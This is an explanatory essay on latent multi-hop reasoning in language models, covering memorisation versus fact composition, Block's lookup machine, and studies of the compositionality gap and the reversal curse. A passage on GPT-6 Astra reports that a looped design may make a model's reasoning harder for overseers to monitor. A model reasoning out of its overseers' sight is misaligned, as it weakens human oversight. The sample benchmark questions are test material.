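The last column leaves out whatever the network needs to pass results along. It assumes one copy of the facts per hop because each hop needs its facts in later layers than the one before. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found some support for this assumption. They trained small transformers on questions about invented people and estimated how much information each one had learned. The estimates fitted best with a model that learns every fact twice if it answers directly, or once if it writes out a chain of thought.

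Suppose a tester has a model with 3 million parameters. It can hold about 6 million bits, or 600,000 answers. That is enough for all the two-hop chains, so the model could get a perfect score on those by looking up answers in a table. But 600,000 answers cover only 7.5% of the three-hop chains. If the tester draws three-hop chains at random and the model gets 90% of them right, it can't be looking up each answer.

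This limit barely constrains the largest models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, could store every three-hop answer about these 1,000 entities many thousands of times over, and a complete table would exceed its capacity only once the chains reached seven hops. The useful limit for such a model is what its training text contained. It can't have memorised an answer that wasn't there, so experimenters keep some chains out of training and test the model on those.

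Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a small model on all the single facts about 500 invented entities, linked by 20 relations, and on a sample of the chained questions. They then tested it on chained questions they had held back. For two-hop questions, training on 20,000 (half of all the possible ones) gave 99.9% accuracy. Three hops took 200,000 questions (a quarter of the possible ones) to reach 95%, and four hops took 2 million (an eighth) to reach 100%. A table of the training questions would not have answered the held-back ones, so the model had learned to combine facts. But the number of training questions it needed depended on the number of possible combinations. When every four-hop question began with the same two relations, 20,000 training questions were enough.

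A model won't necessarily combine facts just because doing so takes less capacity. Johnston and colleagues trained some very small models on people with four relations each, instead of the 17 in their main experiments. These models memorised two-hop answers one by one until they ran out of capacity. They failed on every kind of held-out question, although they had enough capacity to do much better by combining facts. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the models were trapped because they would have had to give up some memorised answers before they could learn the single facts.

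### When the counting argument weakens

The figures above assume that every relation leads back into the same set of 1,000 entities, but many real relations don't. A person's birth city or employer can end a chain about people but can't continue it. If only five of the 20 relations lead to people, there are 100,000 two-hop chains and 500,000 three-hop chains. The model with 3 million parameters has room to store all of them, so its 90% score would not rule out that it had stored the answers.

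Real relations also overlap. The spouse of someone's spouse is the original person, so this chain adds no new answer to store. Basareh and colleagues tested a related case, in which one relation always combined two others, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". For sets of 360 facts or more, learning these facts took a smaller network than learning the same number of random facts. For real relations, E·Rᵏ is therefore an upper limit on the number of separate answers, and a test may rule out only a much smaller store than the formula suggests.

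The argument also depends on the tester sampling chains evenly. People ask about famous songs and presidents far more than about obscure ones. If 1% of the three-hop chains made up 90% of the questions, a table of 80,000 answers would score 90% and take about 400,000 parameters. Uneven frequencies don't make a complete store much smaller. Basareh and colleagues found similar growth in model size when some facts appeared far more often than others, because their models had to learn the rare ones too, whereas a model can score well on an unevenly sampled test without learning them.

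Finally, the question should not give away the answer. With random relations among 1,000 entities, a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. But if 60% of the people in a dataset are American, a store with the single entry "American" for "country of citizenship" correctly answers 60% of the questions that end in that relation, whoever they are about. A score is evidence that a model does more than look up stored answers only to the extent that it beats the best such guess, so some datasets of real facts screen out questions with these cues.

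### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no test of what a machine does, however thorough, could settle whether it is intelligent, meaning that it thinks or reasons at all. This seems to conflict with Ryle's view that inferring is an ability people show in what they do, since a thorough enough test should then settle whether a machine has that ability.

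Block was arguing against the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so he first improved the test by counting a machine as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. He then described a machine that could do this but had no intelligence.

Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Ned Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible, and a machine that uses the list to take an hour-long Turing test. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that starts with all three lines, and so on. It can reply sensibly to anything the judge types for an hour, but it only searches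 a list. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

If Block is right about this machine, the ability to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and it also matters how a machine produces its replies. He supports his judgement about the machine with a story about a man who plays well against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know how the man does it, we stop crediting him with the chess. Block would call Martians intelligent even if their minds were very different from ours, and he excludes only processes as simple as the list search. He admits that he can't say much about what richer processing would involve.

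The obvious reply is that the machine couldn't exist, and Block himself gives the figures for this, starting from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation uses 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The number grows as in E·Rᵏ, with 10¹⁵ choices at each of 100 steps.

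Block answers that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. The view that intelligence is a capacity to reply sensibly is a claim about what intelligence is, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it, even if the machine is physically impossible to build. He adds that it might be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible and can store unlimited information in a small space. He also suggests ways to shrink the machine. It could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and store openings shared by several conversations only once. It need only do as well as ordinary people, who get bored and misread things, so a smaller table plus some conversational tricks might be enough. He concedes that these savings only postpone the explosion in size.

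The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), accepts the logical point but thinks it makes no practical difference. He takes an estimate that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits and increases it to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The number of possible conversations doubles with every bit of information in them, so a table that size can only cover conversations of up to about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so that is about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. His later post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the limit at a few seconds.

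A judge can test a machine on a random sample of conversations, since she can't try them all. Suppose it replies sensibly in three quarters of a sample of 1,000. Shieber calculates that a machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would have less than a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of doing this well.

Block anticipated part of this argument. He considers adding a condition that the machine must avoid an exponentially growing search, and replies that anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion, since the condition is about what happens inside the machine. Shieber agrees that it is about the machine's insides, but argues that behaviour can show whether a machine meets it, given a limit on the machine's size. I think both are right, because Block is refuting a definition of intelligence, while Shieber is describing the evidence an examiner could have about an actual machine.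 But Shieber's evidence depends on drawing evenly from all possible conversations. Human judges tend to ask common questions, so a table of common exchanges plus a few tricks could pass for much longer than a minute.

### What takes the place of the store

The 3-million-parameter model's 90% score on randomly drawn three-hop chains shows that it has no complete table of three-hop answers. It might be joining three single facts, or it might have memorised all 400,000 two-hop answers and be adding one more look-up at the end. The second method takes 420,000 entries, or about 4.2 million bits, which fits easily in the model. The two methods can give identical answers to every question on the test.

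The choice of which questions to hold back from training can help show what a model has learned. Johnston and colleagues trained models on particular facts individually but kept those facts out of the two-hop training questions. The models could answer new combinations of facts if they had already used each fact in the same position in other two-hop questions. They couldn't use a fact in a chain if they had seen it only on its own, which a test that held back only complete questions would have missed. The models had therefore learned more than a table of answers, but not a general ability to use any fact they knew.

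In a more extreme example that doesn't use a table, Block describes a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body to predict what that person would type. It needs no more storage for a year of conversation than for an hour, so Shieber's test wouldn't exclude it. Block tentatively argued that it wouldn't be thinking, but Shieber (2007) reports in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that Block later said this went too far. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection, and leaves open whether passing the Turing Test is sufficient for intelligence.

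Looking inside the network may not settle the remaining question, because the tools for doing so can miss differences that show up in behaviour. Johnston and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a given fact from a network's activations, to find the unmentioned person who links the two hops. The probes did no better on models that combined facts than on models that had memorised the answers, even though only the models that combined facts could answer new questions.

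## Questions that chain facts a model already knows

Those experiments used small models trained on text in which the experimenters had invented every fact. Commercial models learn from text that outsiders can't read. A tester can still ask such a model for single facts, check that it gets them right, and then ask a question that chains them.

### The compositionality gap

A model may say correctly that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his spouse, then give a wrong answer when asked for the spouse of the song's performer. The compositionality gap measures how often this happens:

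gap = 1 − (questions with both hops and the chain right) ÷ (questions with both hops right)

Suppose a tester has 200 two-hop questions. The model knows both single hops for 80 of them and gets the chained question right for 20 of those 80, so its gap is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Suppose it also gets six chained questions right despite missing one of the hops. These six don't affect the gap, but the model must have guessed them or recalled a stored link, and it may have done the same for some of the 20.

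A larger model might know both hops for 160 questions and chain them correctly for 40. Its overall score would be higher, at 20% or more against the smaller model's 13%, because it knows more facts. Its gap would still be 75%, so it would be no better at joining facts.

The term "compositionality gap" comes from *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Ofir Press and colleagues that tested OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 is now only of historical interest, but later researchers kept the paper's method of counting only questions whose individual facts a model already knows. They also examined its dataset, Compositional Celebrities, which has about 8,700 questions. Typical questions ask for the capital of a celebrity's country, or for the writer who won the Nobel Prize in the year the celebrity was born.

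### How a memorising model can pass

The question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year the actress Scarlett Johansson was born?" is meant to be answered in two steps: she was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the Summer Olympics that year. But Johansson is American, and many pages mention her and the United States together. A model that has learned this association can answer correctly without knowing when she was born or where any Olympics took place.

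The model could also answer "United States" without using her name, since that is a common answer to questions about which country something is in. Part of a name can also reveal the answer. If the question is "What is the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is?", the word "Washington" may be enough for the model to produce "The Star-Spangled Banner".

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, checked Compositional Celebrities against Dolma, a public collection of training text. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. The figure was 100% for questions about capitals and lowest, at 21%, for questions asking for the country's name in Urdu. Press and colleagues had tried to write questions that were unlikely to appear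 in training text, but a model doesn't need to have seen the question if it has seen the celebrity and the answer together. Their appearance in the same document doesn't prove that any model used the link. Still, Press and colleagues probably underestimated the gap, because some of GPT-3's correct answers may not have involved combining facts.

### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues then built a dataset without these weaknesses, called SOCRATES (for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"). They started from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and looked for pairs of well-known facts that writers rarely combine. They left out whole types of chain, such as the creator of a novel's main character, because a novel and its author often appear together. They also left out questions that a more direct fact can answer, such as the one about Johansson and the 1984 Olympics.

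Yang and colleagues ran an extra check on questions whose intermediate answer is a country. They gave two other language models only the name of the person or university and asked them to guess the country. If either model guessed correctly, they removed the question. For example, they removed the University of Washington but kept Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel.

Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and removed every question whose first and last items appeared in the same document under any of their known names. This was the largest cut, and it left about 32,000 of some 100,000 questions. They then removed many of the questions about years, which far outnumbered the rest, and ended with 7,232.

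Some checks depend on the model under test. If it gets a chained question right, the tester asks again with the name missing, for example by replacing "Scarlett Johansson" with "the person". If the model still answers correctly, it may have been guessing, so the tester excludes the question. The tester also excludes questions where the model lists several candidates or writes the bridge entity before its answer. Yang and colleagues call the share of the remaining questions answered correctly latent composability, which is 1 minus the compositionality gap computed on those questions.

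To test whether the filters mattered, the researchers made a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types but no filters. Models scored about three times as high on it as on the filtered dataset, so most of the correct answers on an ordinary two-hop test may come from shortcuts.

Companies don't publish their training text, so the 4.8 billion documents are only a stand-in for it. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the check with Google Search for questions whose intermediate answer is a country, on which models had done surprisingly well. Only five models had enough questions left to give a meaningful score, and their scores fell on average by just 3% of their previous value.

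### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. The two best, both from 2024, had these scores for latent composability:

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Bridge entity is a country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Bridge entity is a year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions. The bridge entity is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and a country in only 166. With equal numbers of each type, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. The success with countries also comes from a narrow set of questions, since 131 of the 166 ask for the national anthem or numeric country code of the country where a university is located.

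Yang and colleagues suggest that models see facts about countries combined more often during training, and so get more practice at joining them. Earlier experiments had shown that practice with combined facts helps when researchers train an existing model further, but nobody had tested whether it also helps in a model's main training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. For a held-out group of people, its models nearly always failed to give the birthday of a person's friend, even when they could separately name the friend and give the friend's birthday. Yang and colleagues also cite a proof that chaining is harder for relations like those that pass through a year, but it covers only single-layer transformers.

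Looser associations might also help a model answer the questions about countries. Pages about a university in South Korea are full of Korean names and places, and so are pages about the country's anthem. A network could connect the two through this shared vocabulary even if no page mentions both, and a search for shared documents wouldn't catch it. A person's birth year has much less effect on the words that appear around their name. This is speculation, and it may be only part of the explanation, but the possibility makes the 80% for countries weaker evidence of joining facts than the filters suggest.

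### When the model may write out its steps

The difference between countries and years largely disappears if the model can write a chain of thought. GPT-4o answered 92.8% of the chained questions correctly with a chain of thought, compared with 7.6% when it had to answer immediately. Yang and colleagues found almost no questions that a model got right when it answered immediately but wrong when it wrote out the steps.

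Yang and colleagues think writing out the bridge entity helps because it leaves the model with only an ordinary single hop. In 96% of the cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet still failed with written steps, it had written the wrong bridge entity. They also told it to think step by step but only internally, with a hint to work out the year of birth first. It scored 6.1%, no better than before.

When the model answers wrongly under these conditions, it lacks a way to combine the facts within a single pass through its layers. The tester has checked that it knows both facts, and it nearly always combines them in writing. Ryle's man with the memorised road distances, by contrast, couldn't work out a new distance however long he took. In Ryle's terms, GPT-4o has workshop-possession of these facts when it can write, but something closer to museum-possession when it must answer without writing.

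At first, model size seemed to make little difference to this. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash by only 2.4. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave people's birth years with at least 99% accuracy when the question needed one hop. With one more hop, most of them were close to random guessing, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%. The paper notes that larger models with more training may well do better, and tests of commercial models support this.

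### Chains that pass through numbers

Greenblatt's January 2026 tests made the links between facts arbitrary. Each chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, someone's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. The next question uses that number to identify something unrelated. For example, a model might have to name the winner of the literature Nobel Prize in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. It has to find that rubidium is element 37 and then recall who won in 1937. A third hop might be to give the day of the month on which the winner was born.

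Hardly anyone has a reason to write about rubidium and that novelist together. Yang and colleagues searched for shared documents and removed them, while Greenblatt relied on combinations too odd to have been written down. The guessing baseline is below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. But most of the two-hop questions pass through a number or a year, like the ones on which the models of 2024 did worst. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on two-hop questions is therefore a large improvement over the 5 to 7% that Yang and colleagues reported for questions that pass through a year, even though the two tests use different questions. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because stopping that model from reasoning in writing required a workaround.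 Greenblatt put the chance that they are seriously too high at a little under 10%.

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 include help from filler tokens. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, and the model had to answer immediately after them. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't contain written steps. But the network processes each added token through all its layers, which gives it more positions to compute in. The number of layers stays the same, so filler can't lengthen the longest sequence of steps that fits into a pass. Perhaps it gives the network more chances to find each fact early enough.

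Another of Greenblatt's comparisons shows that the difficulty comes from doing steps in sequence. He asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to add two recalled numbers, such as a person's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, and it got 85.7% right. When he asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, its score fell to 7.3%. The network can recall the two numbers at the same time, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell less, from 89% to 36%.

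Missing facts can't explain such failures. On Greenblatt's main dataset, Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4, which got 31% of the two-hop questions right, so Opus 4.5's compositionality gap on those questions was roughly 70% or more.

Longer chains seem to give a model more chances to make a mistake. If Gemini 3 Pro made each join correctly 60% of the time, it would get 36% of the three-hop questions right, because they need two joins. It actually got 34%. The same calculation predicts about 22% for four-hop questions, but the model scored close to chance on them. This may be partly because they use a somewhat different mix of facts. They may also need more steps in a row than fit into one forward pass, however reliable each step is.

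The choice of facts also matters. When Greenblatt used only facts that he expected models to find more familiar, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, and he wasn't sure why.

### Longer chains and GPT-6 Astra

*Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, measured what models can do without a chain of thought on a much wider set of tasks, including arithmetic, puzzles and multi-hop look-ups. It reported the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of 3 minutes. The study's median forecast was that time horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

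OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the same researchers ran it on their tasks within days. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra scored 100% on the multi-hop look-up task, with chains of up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. The task's name suggests that the prompt supplies the links. If so, the result shows that Astra can follow a long chain internally, but not that it can retrieve a stored fact at every step.

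The time horizon is a rough estimate because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. A direct fit to the short-answer tasks gave 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would score zero on them, the estimate dropped to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the tasks that Astra had mastered gave 9 minutes. The improvement on particular tasks is easier to trust. Astra rose from 44% to 100% on causal reasoning, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku and from 3% to 15% on a related number puzzle.

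In September 2026, Rohan Subramani tested how well Astra could chain stored facts, using mostly his own questions. He compared it with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and told both to answer immediately. He ran each of his 24 prompts at least 20 times, for a total of 540 answers per model. OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning for any of these answers.

One of his questions comes in four lengths. In the shortest version, the model has to recall the inventor Belgrade's international airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The next version replaces "Belgrade" with the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube. The third describes the Danube as the longest river through the German city of Ulm, and the last describes Ulm as the city where Albert Einstein was born.

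| The question starts from | Astra | Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |

All four versions have the same answer, and each adds one hop to the version before. Sol sometimes answered the shortest chain correctly but almost never a longer one. Astra's score fell gradually. The drop from 70% to 62% is only four answers out of 50, which could easily be chance, but the later drop to 20% is too large to be chance. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the length of the chain probably caused the errors.

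Few international airports are named after inventors, so a model could guess the inventor without working out which city the question means. Astra can't have relied on this shortcut most of the time, because it would work equally well for all four versions and Astra's scores depended heavily on the version. A model could also guess the element at the end. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, which leaves about six likely elements, so a random choice among them would be right about one time in six. Astra's four correct answers out of 20 on the longest version are hardly better than that, but its 31 out of 50 on the Ulm version are far better.

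Factors other than a chain's length also affect whether a model answers correctly. In another question, the models had to name the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra was right every time, while Sol was always wrong. When Subramani replaced "sake" with the national drink of a country whose flag he described, Astra was still right every time. He estimates that Astra can handle at most about four or five hops when one or more of the facts is somewhat rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

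Subramani describes his tests as less systematic than the time-horizon work. Asking one question 50 times measures a model's reliability on that question, so the 540 answers are evidence about only 24 questions, all chosen by one person. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question, which makes its lead convincing, but the estimate of four or five hops is much less certain.

### Why Astra can follow longer chains

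One explanation is a change in the network's design. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report in the technology publication *The Information*, based on an anonymous source, that Astra is a looped transformer. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) explains that such a network runs a block of layers several times, each time taking the previous run's output as input. The network produces no text between runs.

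Looping would remove the problem of layer order, because a fact stored in too early a layer to use in one run is available again in the next. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* provides some experimental support for this. It found that looping let a small network combine facts in cases where an ordinary one always failed.

Outsiders don't know how much looping Astra uses, if any. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from this that the model has three or four loops. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny using looping, and Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible. But Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI disputes the story.

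That remark makes depth alone an unlikely explanation. GPT-4 was barely above the guessing baseline on two hops, and a network at most twice as deep would not obviously manage four or five hops. Repeated access to the same facts could matter more than the extra depth. Subramani now leans towards this explanation, and adds that a loop can pass on far more information than a single written token can.

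The alternative explanation is that Astra is simply a more capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems "with fewer written steps". Subramani objects that intelligence in general isn't a mechanism, and that something specific must let the network retrieve more facts in sequence. That is true, but the mechanism need not be looping. A better-trained network might find each fact in earlier layers, or store copies of it in more places. Models also improved greatly between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, well before the reports about Astra.

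Subramani at first suspected contamination, meaning that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test questions, because the early estimates of its time horizon seemed to him too high to be real. He changed his mind when Astra succeeded on questions he had just made up. Those questions can't have been in its training text, although some of the facts in a chain may have appeared there together. He left the answers out of one published version of his results so that later models wouldn't learn them.

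Comparing two models with the same training, one with loops and one without, would help to show whether looping or general ability is the explanation. Only OpenAI could make that comparison for Astra.

### What a correct answer is evidence of

If a model correctly answers an unfamiliar chained question, and guessing and shortcuts are unlikely, it probably has no stored link from the start of the chain to the end. But it still may not have followed the steps in the question. *Layer-Order Inversion* points out that a network might work through the hops one at a time or might have encoded the combined relation as a unit. A network could plausibly have learned a common combination as a unit during training, such as the anthem of a person's country. This is much less plausible for an unusual combination, such as the Nobel Prize winner in a year that depends on rubidium.

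The most direct evidence that models join facts comes from a weak open model, OLMo 7B. Its developers published all its training text in order, along with copies of the model saved during training. Yang and colleagues could therefore search the actual training text, rather than a substitute, to choose questions whose first and last items never appeared together in it. They found 110 such questions for which OLMo had learned both single facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these chained questions correctly at some stage of training. In 12 of those 13 cases, it began to do so only after it had learned both single facts. We would expect this order if the model was combining the facts, though 13 cases are too few to show much about how often it does so.

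Joining facts in this way is a smaller achievement than understanding a proof. The wording of the Belgrade question specifies which facts to look up and in what order, whereas the reader of McKay's proof about finite groups had to work out why anyone would begin with lists and rotations. Multi-hop questions don't require that kind of thinking, so a model could answer all of them correctly without being able to choose a useful next step for itself.

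## Teaching a model invented facts and asking for their consequences

Yang and colleagues searched OLMo's training text. A tester can avoid that search by making the facts up. Suppose the tester teaches a model that Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Nobody has written about these people before, so the model can't already have a stored link from Russ to Showing. If it reliably gives Showing as the birthplace of Russ's spouse, and does as well on many similar questions, it must have combined the two facts.

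Experimenters can teach invented facts by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a small amount of new text. This lets them test a capable model, but the model may not store the new facts the way it stores those from its original training. They can also train a network from scratch on a world in which every fact is invented. They then control everything the network sees, but the network is tiny compared with commercial models.

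### Two invented facts in separate documents

Russ, Hay and Showing come from the fine-tuning experiments of Balesni and colleagues, who invented 693 such trios. Their training text stated each fact in 30 wordings. For 450 of the trios, it also included the chained question, answered both directly and with written steps, so that the models could learn what such questions require. The models saw only the single facts for the other 243 trios, and the researchers tested them on the chained questions.

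The four models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the new chained questions when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer directly. For the two open models, the researchers could also check the probability given to the right city. It was about the same as for the answer to another question picked at random, so these models weren't close to the right answer.

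To check whether the network had stored the facts in layers in the wrong order, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama's first 12 layers on the first fact in each chain and the next 12 on the second, but accuracy stayed near chance. They then added a training objective that rewarded the network for representing the bridge entity partway through a chained question. The network learned to do this for the questions in its training text but not for new ones.

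Models did answer some questions directly when both facts of a trio were in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of joining facts than it looks, because Russ then appears shortly before Showing, and training can link the two names without Hay. Llama also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with facts from ten other trios.

Balesni and colleagues at first called the failure with separate documents the "two-hop curse" and concluded that language models have no general ability to combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps.

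### One invented fact and one real one

They changed their minds after a later experiment, in which they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts that linked fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". The model already knew from its main training that Martin Odersky created Scala. They then asked the model who created Nadia's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the chained questions directly.

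That is well above chance, and no text connects Nadia with Odersky, so some of the answers must come from joining two facts inside the network. The model was still unreliable. Assuming it could succeed only where it knew the real fact, it joined the facts in roughly three cases out of ten, a compositionality gap of about 70%.

Balesni and colleagues now conclude that language models can combine facts without writing out the intermediate step, and that their first result depended on both facts being new. They suspect the difficulty comes from the bridge entity's two roles. When a network learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce activations that make "Hay" the next word. To find Hay's birthplace, it needs the activations it has after reading "Hay" in the prompt. Nothing in the fine-tuning makes these two sets of activations alike. A written chain of thought avoids the problem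 because the network writes "Hay" and then reads it. The researchers say they can't fully explain why one real fact is enough to help.

### The reversal curse

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions, but when given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model failed in the other direction. Given a description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

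GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The evidence from GPT-3 is cleaner, because outsiders can't tell how often GPT-4's training text mentioned each pair in each order. GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so it was able to make the inference, but the facts it had stored during training often worked in only one direction.

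A fair test needs a reversed question whose answer follows from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names isn't always enough. If Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, then Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, so "mother" must also change to "son".

Researchers have since found an explanation and several remedies. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer, that training on facts in one direction leaves the weights for the other direction at zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but the names intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed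 questions.

Another remedy is to hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried this with two kinds of model on facts about invented celebrities. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from almost zero to 86% for one and 45% for the other, but fell to zero if the training never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for. The activations for 20 facts were also far from those for the same facts reversed, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably tell these pairs from certain pairs of different facts. They infer that the models had stored each fact twice, once for each direction, so a model could pass a reversal test without a single representation of the fact that works both ways. However, their tools could have missed a more complicated link between the two.

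### Facts that a network has practised combining

Training a network from scratch lets experimenters control exactly which facts it has seen in combination, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps what it learned before. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, designed an experiment that many later researchers have copied. They invented a world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts about each, or 40,000 facts in total, and trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop chains built from only 95% of the facts. We can call those facts practised, and the other 5%, which the network saw only individually, unpractised.

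After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned its training text almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new chains of practised facts had not exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues continued training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these chains rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed shift from memorising to generalising "grokking". Accuracy on chains of unpractised facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

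Their explanation is a version of the counting argument. To memorise everything, the network must store 40,000 facts and 273,600 chains, or 313,600 entries. To combine facts, it needs all 40,000 facts in its lower layers for the first hop and a second copy of the 38,000 practised facts in its upper layers for the second hop, or 78,000 entries, about a quarter as many. Training slightly favours solutions that store less, so the network slowly moves from memorising chains to combining facts. If this is right, more chains per fact should speed up the change, and they did. With 18 chains per fact instead of about 7, the network reached 96.7% on new chains before it had finished learning its training text.

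The network failed with unpractised facts because training never required it to use them as a second hop, and so never pushed it to store copies of them in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues also tested comparing two entities, for example by age, which needs no second hop. The network learned to do this even for unpractised facts, because it could look up both ages in the same layers at the same time. Greenblatt's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar contrast between adding two recalled numbers and using one recalled fact to find another.

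### Which hop needs the practice

Wang and colleagues tested chains in which both facts were practised or both were unpractised. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* adds the two mixed cases, using a world of the same size. The last column of the table shows results for a looped version of the network.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
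| Unpractised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

The ordinary network could use a fact it had never combined with anything as the first step in a chain, but not as the last. It answered correctly when asked about each of these facts alone.

A chained question consists of a starting entity, a first relation and a second relation. By layer 5 of the network's eight layers, the activations at the first relation represent the bridge entity. The upper layers must then combine the bridge entity with the second relation to find the answer. When the network learns the second fact separately, the bridge entity is a word in the prompt. The lower layers use it to find the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn that answer into an output word. This gives the upper layers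 no training in using an entity to look up something else.

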